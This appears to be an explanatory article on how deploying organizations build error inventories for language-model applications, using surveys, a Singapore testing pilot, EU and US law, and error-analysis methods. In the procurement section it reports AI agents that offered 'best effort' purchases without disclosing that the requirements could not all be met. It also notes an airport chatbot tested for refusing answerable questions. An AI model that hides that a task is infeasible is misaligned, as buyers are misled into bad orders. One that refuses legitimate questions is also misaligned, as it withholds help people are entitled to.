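# How deploying organizations map a model's failure modes on their own tasks

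## What an error inventory is

An error inventory is an organization's list of the ways an AI system fails on that organization's own work, with estimates of how often each failure happens and how much harm it does. Most organizations that need one are outside the AI industry, such as hospitals whose software drafts clinical notes, banks whose software writes to clients, law firms, insurers and tax offices. They rent or download a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or they buy a finished product built on one. They then use it for tasks the model's maker never saw.

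A body in this position is a deploying organization. European law has nearly the same category. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines a "deployer" as any person, public authority or other body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal use. The legal term also covers companies that run their own models. A deploying organization did not train the model, so when the output looks odd, it has no training records or model engineers to consult and has to investigate for itself.

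### The model and the application

Staff almost never use the bare model. They use an application, which combines the model with a prompt (the written instructions sent with each request), documents that the software looks up, other programs that it can call, a screen, and often a person who reads the result before it goes anywhere. An output is one finished product of the application, such as a letter or a completed booking. The AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. Under one of its recitals, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, models are essential components of AI systems but do not constitute systems on their own.

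The distinction matters because the errors depend on the application. A model can summarize the wrong patient's scan once it has access to a hospital's archive. The same model may start refusing harmless questions about opening hours if a bank's prompt warns it against giving investment advice.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, recruited 50 doctors to check notes that a language model had written from transcripts of primary-care consultations. The doctors looked for hallucinations (statements with no basis in the transcript) and omissions (relevant facts that the note left out). The team tried 18 versions of the application on 25 transcripts each. One prompt produced four serious hallucinations across the 25 notes, and a rewritten prompt produced one. A drop that small could be due to chance. But when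 the team had the model first break the transcript into separate facts, serious hallucinations rose from four to 25, and serious omissions roughly doubled, from 24 to 47.

Adding software around a model can also reduce errors. For treatment decisions in acute stroke, *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared a standalone model with an application that divides the reasoning among several model-driven agents. With the application, the average hallucination rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6%, and omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. But an organization cannot assume that another model would improve as much. In a test of how well AI systems serve their users' interests, *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same surrounding software raised one model's score on one measure to the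 top of the scale and left another model's score unchanged.

The human checker is also part of the application, and checkers vary in how many errors they catch, so their performance needs to be measured. *For the record*, a review of research on software that turns clinical conversations into notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients did far worse, missing two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The tasks differ, and a garbled word is probably easier to notice than a wrong fact in a fluent sentence.

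Terms in this field don't have settled meanings, which can confuse a buyer reading a supplier's test report. A framework for public bodies, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, reserves "testing" for the whole system and "evaluation" for the model. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent (an application that takes actions over many steps) means evaluating the model and its surrounding software together.

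### From one trace to a list

*AI Evals*, hamel.dev's guide for engineers and product managers, defines a trace as the complete record of actions, messages, tool calls and data retrievals from a user's query to the final response. For example, an insurer might use an assistant to draft letters refusing claims. When a claims handler asks for a letter, the software fetches the claim file and the policy, and the model writes a draft for the handler to edit and sign. The trace is the full record of that run, from the request through the retrieved documents to the draft.

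Traces matter because a bad output often looks fine. A letter with the wrong date reads as smoothly as one with the right date, and only the trace shows which document the date came from. For applications that take actions, even the trace may not be enough. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its run that the flight is booked. The run succeeded only if the reservation exists in the airline's database.

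Suppose the insurer's reviewers notice that some letters give the appeal deadline from the standard policy even though an amendment to the customer's own policy sets a different one. A failure mode like this is a recurring way the application goes wrong, described clearly enough that two reviewers would recognize it. "Inaccurate letter" would be too vague a description, because reviewers could disagree about whether a given letter was inaccurate, and nobody would know what to fix.

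Severity is how much harm an error would do if nobody corrected it. Asgari and colleagues used a rule simple enough for a busy doctor to apply. They called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and "minor" otherwise. Assuming that the error goes uncorrected keeps its severity separate from whether a checker would catch it.

An error profile is the way errors are spread over failure modes and kinds of task. In the clinical notes, 1.47% of sentences were hallucinations, and 44% of those were major. Omissions affected 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts, and 16.7% of those were major. A hallucination was therefore more likely to be major than an omission, but the doctors marked 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations, because the transcripts were much longer than the notes. A hospital that knew only the combined error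 rate would not know whether to tell its doctors to look for invented facts or missing ones.

An error inventory lists the ways a model fails on an organization's tasks, with the rate and severity of each failure and a note of how it was discovered. Engineers often already have a partial inventory, called a failure taxonomy, which hamel.dev describes as a list of the specific ways an application fails.

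### One row of an inventory

For the imaginary insurer, a complete row might look like this (set upright here, so that each column of the inventory becomes a line).

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | Letter gives the appeal deadline from the standard policy although an amendment to the customer's policy sets a different one |
| Example | Draft of 11 February: "You have 30 days to appeal." The customer's amendment allows 60. |
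| Estimated rate | 6 of 400 refusal letters, or 1.5% (95% confidence interval: 0.7% to 3.2%) |
| Severity | High. A customer with a good case may give up the appeal. |
| How found | A customer's complaint in January; reviewers then read a random 400 of February's refusal letters |
| Who catches it | The claims handler who signs the letter, sometimes. Handlers had corrected 2 of the 6 before posting. |

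The confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could be because of chance in which 400 letters were chosen. If the insurer sends 8,000 refusal letters a month, 1.5% means about 120 faulty drafts, but the sample is compatible with anything from about 55 to about 260. If handlers miss two thirds of the 120, about 80 customers a month receive a wrong deadline. The figure of 80 is the least certain because it rests on two corrections out of six errors, a result that would be unsurprising whether handlers catch 10% of these errors or 70%. In an honest inventory, such a figure is marked as a guess and placed near the top of the list of things to measure next.

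The traces behind the six letters might show that the software retrieved the standard policy every time and never the amendment. In that case a better model would not help much, because without the amendment it would lack the correct date and write the wrong one just as confidently.

The row can also go out of date, because its rate applies only to one combination of model, prompt, documents and checking procedure. In the clinical notes, one change to such a combination raised the number of serious hallucinations from four to 25. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* recommends reporting the configuration used to collect the evidence. The insurer would therefore record a date and version number beside the rate, and draw a new sample after a significant change.

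### Why the model's maker cannot fill in the row

The maker does not have the insurer's letters. A rate always applies to some population of cases, and *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that, for a system in use, the conditions of deployment define that population. The paper compares this to automated driving, where an evaluation covers particular roads, weather and traffic, and any claim beyond them needs more evidence. Similarly, an insurer that sells mostly amended policies will see the deadline error far more often than one that sells mostly standard policies, even if both use the same software.

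OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) also acknowledges that the company's own tests of its models cannot reveal everything needed to ensure that a model will perform in a specific workflow at a specific business. As a seller, OpenAI has some interest in leaving the testing to its customers, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its word.

The maker also lacks the organization's standard of correctness. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a government-owned non-profit that paired organizations with specialist testers, argues in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* that context and complexity set a real application apart from a general-purpose model. In its medical example, a generic measure of summary quality might give every fact in a colonoscopy report equal weight, but for the hospital a missing polyp count could invalidate the whole summary. The Foundation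 also points out that even a standard measure such as "faithfulness" is ambiguous. It can mean that the source supports every statement in the output, or only that the source contradicts none of them. A letter with an invented but plausible courtesy passes only on the looser reading, so somebody at the insurer has to decide which reading to use.

Sometimes the only standard is how the people who do the work usually do it. For example, a practice's doctors might rewrite an AI-drafted reply to a patient even if it is medically sound. To evaluate AI drafts, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) built a comparison set of real responses with staff of the health system Dartmouth Health and analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. It concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would have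 spent writing replies themselves.

How serious an error is depends on what happens to the output next. A wrong deadline in a letter can make a customer lose the right to appeal, while the same mistake in a summary only briefly irritates an experienced handler who knows the policy by heart.

The maker's knowledge is still useful. There may also be a vendor between the maker and the insurer that built the letter-drafting product on somebody else's model (a "downstream provider" in the AI Act's terms). A vendor with twenty insurers as clients may well know that policy amendments cause trouble, so the insurer should ask. The insurer would then know where to look, but it would still have to count the errors in its own letters.

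Model makers mostly publish benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed, usually public set of test tasks used to score many models. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions. Benchmark scores can help an organization choose a model to start with, but whether they predict the errors in a particular deployment is an empirical question.

### Existence, rate and harm

An error inventory has to record which failures occur in an application, how often each occurs, and how much harm each does. Evidence that establishes one of these can be nearly useless for establishing another.

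A single trace can prove that a failure exists, but showing that a failure is absent or very rare takes many more. If reviewers read 100 random letters and find no wrong deadlines, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Even specialists can underestimate the sample needed. In a guest article for the AI Verify Foundation, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that it takes about 10,000 test prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. In fact, 10,000 independent random prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

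In expert red-teaming, people who know the field try to make the application fail. They can find failures in a day that a year of reading random outputs would miss, but their results don't show how often the application fails in normal use. If a claims lawyer invents 50 awkward cases and an insurer's assistant fails on 20 of them, 40% is the failure rate on the lawyer's cases, not on the mail the insurer receives.

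To estimate an error rate, the insurer needs outputs that represent its ordinary work. The direct way to get them is sampled review, in which people check a randomly chosen fraction of live outputs. A second language model (an "LLM judge") can do some of the grading, which makes large samples practical, but its mistakes then enter the count. A pilot audit, which is a limited release with a set checking procedure, can supply a rate before wider use if the pilot's cases resemble the later ones.

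To find out what a wrong deadline does to a customer, the insurer has to ask someone who handles appeals or follow up with the customers who were given one, because counting the errors doesn't show how much harm they cause. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A list ordered by frequency alone leaves out severity, so it can rank a minor failure above a serious one. If the assistant also gets the customer's title wrong in 9% of letters, that failure is six times as common as the wrong deadline but matters much less.

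*Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) warns that people who follow up real consequences can mistake the effects of workflow constraints, incentives or the way staff interact with the system for the model's performance. Suppose appeals against refused claims fall by a fifth in the months after staff start using the assistant. The letters may explain the refusals better. But customers may be reading the wrong deadline and giving up, or managers may have raised the daily quota at the same time and handlers stopped enclosing the appeal form.

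## What deploying organizations report doing

Organizations seldom publish their error inventories. Most of the evidence on how they look for errors comes from surveys and interviews, plus one program in Singapore in which outside firms tested 17 working applications. Nearly all of this evidence consists of people describing how they check, and the researchers rarely see what the checks caught.

### Checking by people, usually without a test set

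For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked engineers how they evaluate the agents they run. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in full production and six with a pilot. They also collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in production or pilot use. Seventeen of the interviewed teams relied on closed models from outside companies, and 14 teams did no further training, so most were in roughly the same position as the insurer in the last section. But the interviewees were all engineers, and some of their firms sell to other businesses. A hospital that buys a finished product probably has fewer people who could answer the same questions.

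Fifteen of the 20 teams (75%) had no benchmark, a term Pan and colleagues use for any curated set of tasks with expected answers, including a team's own. These teams compared versions on live users (A/B testing), collected user feedback and monitored the system in production. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, one started from scratch and had experts label the right answers. The other four assembled theirs from logs, old test cases and support tickets.

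Teams in human resources, infrastructure and analytics use much the same routine. They write a small "golden" set of questions with agreed answers, record how people use the application, and add cases from that use once an expert has reviewed them. A set built this way is good for catching known failures when they recur, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate because it isn't a random sample.

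Of the 31 teams that answered this survey question, 23 (74%) used human checking, 16 (52%) used an LLM judge and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. The number of answers is small because respondents could skip any question. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share using human checking could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through events linked to Berkeley and through professional networks, and they ask readers not to treat their results as fixed prevalence estimates. They also write in their abstract that 74% of agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation. This overstates the finding a little, because respondents could tick several methods and the figure counts everyone who uses people at all.

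"Human checking" is also a broad category. It includes experts who grade outputs before launch and engineers who approve each of an agent's suggestions before the agent acts on it. An engineer who rejects a bad suggestion prevents an error, but the organization learns nothing about how often such errors occur unless somebody logs the rejection.

### Why real tasks are hard to verify

Programmers can check code within minutes by compiling it and running tests. Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no comparable check. One team, whose agents help clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, learned of mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in a patient's approval. Feedback that slow is also hard to use, because the prompt or the model may have changed by the time a loss appears.

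Teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and some spent months collecting and labeling their own. A company that makes voice agents couldn't reuse a test set across clients, because each client had its own tools and localized dialogue.

Many teams also have no baseline for their agent's error rate. Only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff that would otherwise do the work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. One human-resources agent had replaced a mixture of people and software, which made a clean comparison difficult. Such an organization might know that 3% of its drafts are wrong but not whether the old process was worse.

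Teams often limit the damage an error can do. In the survey, 68% of agents ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and about half served the organization's own employees. One agent that investigates software outages can write a report for an engineer but cannot change the live system. Such limits probably protect people better than a mediocre test set would. But a team will need a new list of errors if it later lets the agent act alone.

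### Doubts about updates

An inventory of a model's failure modes goes out of date when the supplier replaces the model. One team in the interviews kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades had broken its workflows.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaEval*, surveyed AI product companies in December 2025 and January 2026 about how they evaluate their products. They invited 50 companies from one start-up accelerator, and 27 replied. After a model update or prompt change, 17 of the 27 (63%) had low confidence that the new version was better, two had no confidence, and seven had high confidence. Seven companies (26%) had no explicit criteria for evaluating outputs, nine relied on a small golden set that somebody inspected by hand, and only three had a structured test set with automated scoring. At 19 of the companies, developers did the testing as a side task.

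The respondents are mostly young firms selling AI products to other businesses, and a large bank with a department for checking its models might answer quite differently. A company's confidence in an update also doesn't establish that the update works. Some companies that doubt their updates may be shipping real improvements, and a company with a neat test set may feel sure of an update that fails on cases the set leaves out.

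Lu and colleagues also asked about technical problems. Sixteen companies named inconsistent output, 14 named failures to follow instructions in complex situations, and 11 named hallucinations. These counts may not reflect how often each failure occurs, because developers notice inconsistent output whenever they run the same request twice, while a fluent hallucination can go unnoticed for months.

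### Turning a company's work into a test

Lu and colleagues then built a test from the work of seven companies, spending about a month with each. The companies' first descriptions of their needs were often misleading. A clinical-data firm asked for Word documents to be turned into JSON, a structured data format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job required four linked reasoning tasks: identifying the phase of a drug trial, extracting the rules that trigger a visit, matching them to form fields and checking the constraints. The researchers and the firm considered which part could be tested on its own, such as calculating the range of dates in which each patient visit may take place.

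Correct answers were often not written down, so the researchers took them from past business decisions. For résumé screening, the answer key was the list of candidates a company had chosen to interview. Each company's tasks went through three or four rounds of correction, and several companies raised their standards as the models improved.

The researchers ended up with 94 tasks, which they estimate would take professionals 2,420 hours. They ran six models inside four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. The table gives the scores out of 100.

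| Field (number of tasks) | Example | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human resources (11) | Pick 6 of 24 applicants for interview | 20.2 | 30.0 | 38.9 |
| Healthcare and life sciences (16) | Calculate permitted visit dates in a cancer drug trial | 27.9 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Finance and investment (22) | Write a market report from a start-up's business plan | 38.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
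| Software engineering (11) | Build a poetry app from a 200-line specification | 42.0 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Procurement and operations (23) | Find the cheapest suitable set among 2,000 circuit boards | 30.9 | 61.7 | 88.1 |
| Technology research (11) | Report on the fortunes of AI start-ups | 48.4 | 62.0 | 76.4 |

The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in its Claude Code, averaged 64.4, while the same model averaged 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex. Newer models have overtaken all six, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. For a buyer, the differences between fields are more useful than the average. The best combination scored 35.9 on human resources, for example, which a recruitment agency would not guess from the average alone.

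If the company's shortlist also had six names, choosing six of 24 applicants at random would score 25 on average, so a score of 30 may be little better than chance. But the score measures agreement with one company's recruiters, and an applicant they passed over is not necessarily a wrong choice.

Small gaps between products may be noise. Lu and colleagues repeated the whole test only for the best combination, three times, and the 95% confidence interval they report (plus or minus 1.83 points) is actually one standard deviation. With three runs, a 95% interval would be about plus or minus 4.5 points. That margin is larger than Claude Code's lead over two of its rivals, but smaller than its 11-point lead over Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the LLM judge for some of the tasks, so it graded its own work.

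The researchers also looked at why runs failed and describe six failure modes. Some errors spread. For example, a wrong starting date in a drug trial makes the date of every later visit wrong. Some long reports contradicted themselves, giving a market's size as $50 billion in one section and $80 billion two pages later. Agents handled factual qualifications in résumés but struggled to infer soft skills. In research tasks, they missed bad news because their searches mostly returned success stories. Some agents produced reasonable analyses in a format that the next piece of software couldn't use.

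Perhaps the most worrying cases came from procurement. When the requirements conflicted and no purchase could satisfy them all, most responses offered a "best effort" purchase with no mention that the problem had no solution, and a buyer might well place that order.

Error rates can also depend heavily on the size of the task. For example, when agents combined figures from several documents, they put about 5% of the figures in the wrong row or column on tasks with fewer than 20 figures, and about 25% on tasks with more than 100. A bank would need to know how large its own tables are to guess which rate is closer to its own.

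### Outside testers in Singapore

From February to May 2025, the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, a Singapore government agency, ran the pilot. The applications tested included a hospital's summaries of medical reports, a bank's draft emails to wealthy clients and an airport's chatbot. Twelve of the 17 applications were for staff and the rest were for the public.

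Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Inaccurate or incomplete output came up in 15 of the 17 cases. Breaches of industry rules or internal compliance requirements came up in nine, as did unsafe content. Reputation and unfair bias each came up in five, and security and leaked data in three. The details depended heavily on the setting. A company supplying chatbots to Malaysian public bodies worried about religious and racial offense, while the testing at Changi Airport measured how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered.

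The testers drew their test data from four sources. Ten cases used simulated situations, mostly unusual ones, nine used data made for or taken from the particular application, and seven used red-teaming. The remaining five appear to have used public benchmarks, although the AI Verify Foundation's chart mislabels the bar for them.

Testers used benchmarks for risks that are much the same across deployments, such as toxic language or insecure code. They did not use them to check whether answers drawn from a deployer's own documents were correct and complete. Benchmarks therefore offered little help with inaccuracy, the deployers' most common worry. The testing firms sell bespoke testing, so they had a commercial reason to prefer it, but a public test set probably could not have contained the deployers' documents.

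Testers had trouble finding suitable data in 13 of the 17 cases. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but they needed new annotations before anyone could test with them. Testers could not use live production data during the pilot, although most of the applications already had users. Most testers had a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find many failures but not to estimate failure rates if the test cases are simulated or adversarial.

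At the hospital, the testers also checked the application's intermediate steps. They compared the facts it had extracted from medical reports with a correct version, and ran the facts through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see which recommendation should have followed. The hospital can use checks like these to tell whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or a misapplied guideline, which need different fixes.

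Most cases used both people and LLM judges for grading, and about four in five used each. The exact counts are uncertain because the report's table lists 14 cases with human review and 13 with LLM judges, while the accompanying text reverses the two numbers.

The organizers did not ask for the test results, which limits what anyone can learn from the pilot. Two firms tested the same airport chatbot. PRISM Eval used thousands of automated attacks, and Guardrails AI simulated a wide range of customers. Comparing their results might have shown which approach found more failures, or whether each found failures the other missed. Neither the pilot's report nor the two surveys of practice contain such a comparison. The surveys record which methods are common, and a method can be common because it is cheap or familiar rather than effective.

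The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025. By May 2026 the total had reached 30 applications, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total seems to include the original 17, since the newest group had 13. The new cases included a legal research tool at the Singapore Academy of Law and a hospital chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and dosing. A Thai technology company had its internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. Singapore also announced an accreditation program for testing firms.

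Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), participants publish their test design, their thresholds for a good result, the difficulties they met and the effort involved, but the results stay confidential. The published cases can therefore help a newcomer plan a test, but not predict what it will find. Newcomers may need the most help with planning. In the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance*, Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS says that running tests and computing numbers is easy, and that the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them.

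The participants volunteered and are probably more careful than most. Partnership on AI's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust* describes demand for independent testing as low. The reasons it gives include unclear regulatory expectations and companies' reluctance to expose their systems to outsiders.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main duties fall on deployers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the instructions for use, provide competent human oversight, monitor the system's operation, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. The article does not require them to estimate an error rate. These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in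 July 2026 and postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

US federal policy requires more testing, but only by federal agencies. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, White House budget director Vought (2025) ordered agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency without access to the model can test it by querying the service and observing the outputs. Agencies must keep monitoring the AI after deployment, with periodic human review where feasible. They had until 3 April 2026 to document their compliance, and must stop any high-impact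 use that does not comply unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt, though agencies should still follow the same practices where practicable.

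## Reading outputs and sorting the errors

An organization without a test set can still read its application's outputs. In what engineers call error analysis, a reviewer reads a batch of traces, notes what went wrong in each, and sorts the notes into defined categories, which together form an error taxonomy. This fills in the first column of an error inventory, the failure modes, but gives only a rough idea of their rates.

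One well-known version comes from Hamel Husain, a machine-learning consultant, and Shreya Shankar, a computer scientist, who have taught it to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe four steps: collecting traces, "open coding", "axial coding" and repeating the process. The two coding terms come from qualitative social research, where coding means attaching labels to passages of text. Husain and Shankar base the advice on their own projects rather than on controlled comparisons, and they sell a course on it. They present it as opinion about what usually works, which seems fair.

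### Reading the traces

The pool of traces should be varied. An insurer might include home and motor claims, long and short files, and standard and amended policies. Husain and Shankar suggest about 100 traces. In *Error analysis to find failure modes*, a set of notes from their course, Strick van Linschoten (2025) reports Husain's explanation that 100 is just a magic number to get people started.

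An organization that hasn't launched its application yet can invent requests and run them through it. The course recommends choosing at least three ways requests differ, such as the type of user, the feature and the complexity of the question, and writing requests for many combinations of these. But Husain and Shankar warn in their longer guide on hamel.dev that model-written test data often misses the quirks of medical records and legal filings, so hospitals and law firms should get real cases as early as they can.

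In open coding, a domain expert reads each trace and writes notes on anything that looks wrong, without a preset list of categories. At the insurer, the expert would be an experienced claims handler. The notes should include problems that are not the model's fault, such as a shipping notice that lacks a tracking link. The expert leaves tracing causes for later, because it is slow and the organization may decide not to fix the problem.

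When a trace contains several errors, Husain and Shankar recommend starting with the first, because early errors cause later ones. If the software opens the wrong customer's file, the letter will have the wrong name, claim number and reason for refusal, and noting each separately would make one problem look like three. However, recording only the first error misses those that tend to come late, such as a missing appeal form at the end of the letter. Husain and Shankar allow reviewers to record every independent failure if they have time, which is probably worth doing for an inventory.

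The expert should read at least the first 30 traces without AI suggestions. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) explain that an agent's early guesses can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that take product knowledge to recognize. After that, the agent searches the remaining traces for likely instances of the failures in the expert's notes, and the expert accepts or rejects each one. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes a tool that updates the list of failure modes while the expert is still annotating, checks earlier traces for each new pattern, and uses the labels so far to pick the next trace.

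According to Strick van Linschoten's notes, reading 100 traces takes around an hour, or 36 seconds each. That may be enough for short chatbot exchanges, but a claims handler who has to compare each letter with a policy and a claim file might need ten minutes per letter, or about 17 hours for 100 letters.

### From notes to categories

Axial coding is the sorting of the notes. Suppose the insurer's expert has read 30 refusal letters and written these five notes.

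| Letter | Note | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Says 30 days to appeal. Her amendment allows 60. | Standard term, amended policy |
| 11 | Excess given as $500. It's been $250 since the May amendment. | Standard term, amended policy |
| 17 | "As our engineer found on his visit." Nobody visited. | Unrecorded fact |
| 23 | Refused as flood damage, but his amendment adds flood cover. | Standard term, amended policy |
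| 29 | Mentions a phone call on 3 March. Nothing in the call log. | Unrecorded fact |

Letters 4 and 29 both contain wrong dates, but their errors belong in separate categories. The first probably occurred because the software failed to use a document, and the second probably because the model made something up, so fixing one would not fix the other.

Each category then needs a definition that a second reviewer could apply. The first category might cover letters that rely on a term of the standard policy when an amendment in force at the time of the loss sets a different one. The second might cover letters that contain a statement about the claim or the customer that no document on file supports. The definitions also have to settle borderline cases. For example, a letter that cites a nonexistent amendment belongs in the second category, because no document supports the citation.

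Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) followed explicit rules when they sorted failures of AI agents in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They merged labels that described the same mechanism, and split failures that looked alike if the cause, the warning sign or the remedy differed. An insurer could also split failures that differ in severity. A wrong appeal deadline and a wrong excess may have the same cause, but only the wrong deadline can make a customer lose the right to appeal, so it should have its own row in the inventory.

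A language model can propose the groupings, but they need checking. Husain and Shankar give the example of a model that groups "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" together as login issues, although the first is a stability problem and the second is a speed problem.

Once the definitions are settled, the expert rereads all 30 letters and counts again. The numbers often change. For example, the expert may have passed letter 2 even though it had the same error as letter 4, because they had not yet thought to open the amendments.

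### When to stop

Husain and Shankar advise reviewing traces until saturation, the point at which further traces neither reveal new failure modes nor change the existing ones. They recommend reviewing at least 100 traces, and more if the reviewer is still learning.

The list may still be incomplete after the reader reaches saturation. In the insurer's example, the wrong deadline appears in 1.5% of refusal letters, so an expert who read 100 of them at random would have a 22% chance of seeing none with the wrong deadline. The reader's feeling of having seen every failure mode is a poor guide to rare ones, but statisticians can estimate from a random sample how many remain unseen.

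A varied pool makes the error much easier to find. Suppose one policy in ten has an amendment, and the error occurs in 15% of the letters about those policies and in no others. A pool of 100 letters, 30 of them about amended policies, would miss the error less than 1% of the time. But it would contain four or five wrong deadlines, about three times the true rate, so its counts can't go into the rate column. The insurer also has to suspect in advance that amendments matter.

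Help from an agent distorts the counts in a similar way, because the agent looks for more of what the expert has already found. It can also cause saturation too early. If the agent chooses traces that resemble known failures, the expert will stop seeing new kinds of failure partly because nobody is checking other kinds of traces. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch, and if an organization uses an agent, it would be better to apply the stopping rule only to those.

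### Reviewers change their standard as they read

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners develop checks for a model's outputs. The model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants graded outputs as good or bad, while a tool called EvalGen generated automatic checks and kept the ones that best matched their grades.

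People needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them at first failed any output containing an item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often the model fell short, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of the two also twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

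The study was small, participants had at most 40 minutes, and most worked on a task that Shankar and colleagues had supplied. A claims lawyer who has applied the same rules for 20 years might drift less. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, since participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw. The researchers point out that teachers also revise their grading rubrics as they read more students' work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers kept drifting and disagreeing over several rounds, even after the task became simpler.

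Husain and Shankar therefore advise against writing a detailed rubric (a list of criteria for judging an output) before reading any outputs. Reviewers can focus so much on the rubric that they overlook problems it doesn't mention.

Some evidence on rubrics written in advance comes from *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft paper by Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026). A language model wrote rubrics for 259 spreadsheet tasks using only the request and the original workbook. A second procedure also checked each rubric against attempts at the task and revised it where needed. A judge model passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets with the first set of rubrics and 29.5% with the second.

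This support for reading outputs first is weaker than it appears, because the second procedure also had access to the changes that a correct solution makes, which is a large advantage. The procedure left most of its rubrics unrevised after checking them against an attempt, and revisions based on a single attempt did not change the grading. The results were more promising when the attempts came from three different families of models. AI reviewers audited 19 of the revisions that only this variety had prompted, and judged that 11 made the rubrics better and four made them worse.

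The two kinds of drift call for different responses. A reviewer who adds a criterion has usually learned something about the work, but one who relaxes a criterion because the model keeps failing it may be lowering the standard to suit the software. The insurer, for example, should not settle for getting most deadlines right, however often the model gets them wrong. Organizations can write down rules that come from law, contracts or medical guidelines before anyone reads the first trace, and Husain and Shankar make a similar exception for fixed constraints such as never mentioning a competitor.

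Whenever the grading standard changes, the reviewer has to regrade the earlier traces. Otherwise the count mixes two standards, and a failure mode can seem to become more common only because the reviewer learned to recognize it on the second day.

### Do two reviewers see the same errors?

Two people can test whether a failure mode's definition is clear enough by independently labeling the same outputs, for example 100 letters, and comparing their results.

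| | Second reviewer fails it | Second reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer fails it | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reviewer passes it | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 letters, but two people who failed letters at random would also agree on many. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

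The first reviewer fails 30% of the letters and the second 25%. By chance, both would fail a letter 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and both would pass it 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. With observed agreement of 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" agreement, though the cut-offs are arbitrary.

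Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, particularly for rare failures. Suppose both reviewers failed only two letters, both passed 83, and split on the other 15 as before, 10 one way and 5 the other. They would still agree on 85 of 100 letters, but kappa would be only about 0.13. They would agree on just two of the 17 letters that at least one of them failed. For a rare and serious failure, the organization should review those 17 letters one by one rather than rely on the 85% agreement rate.

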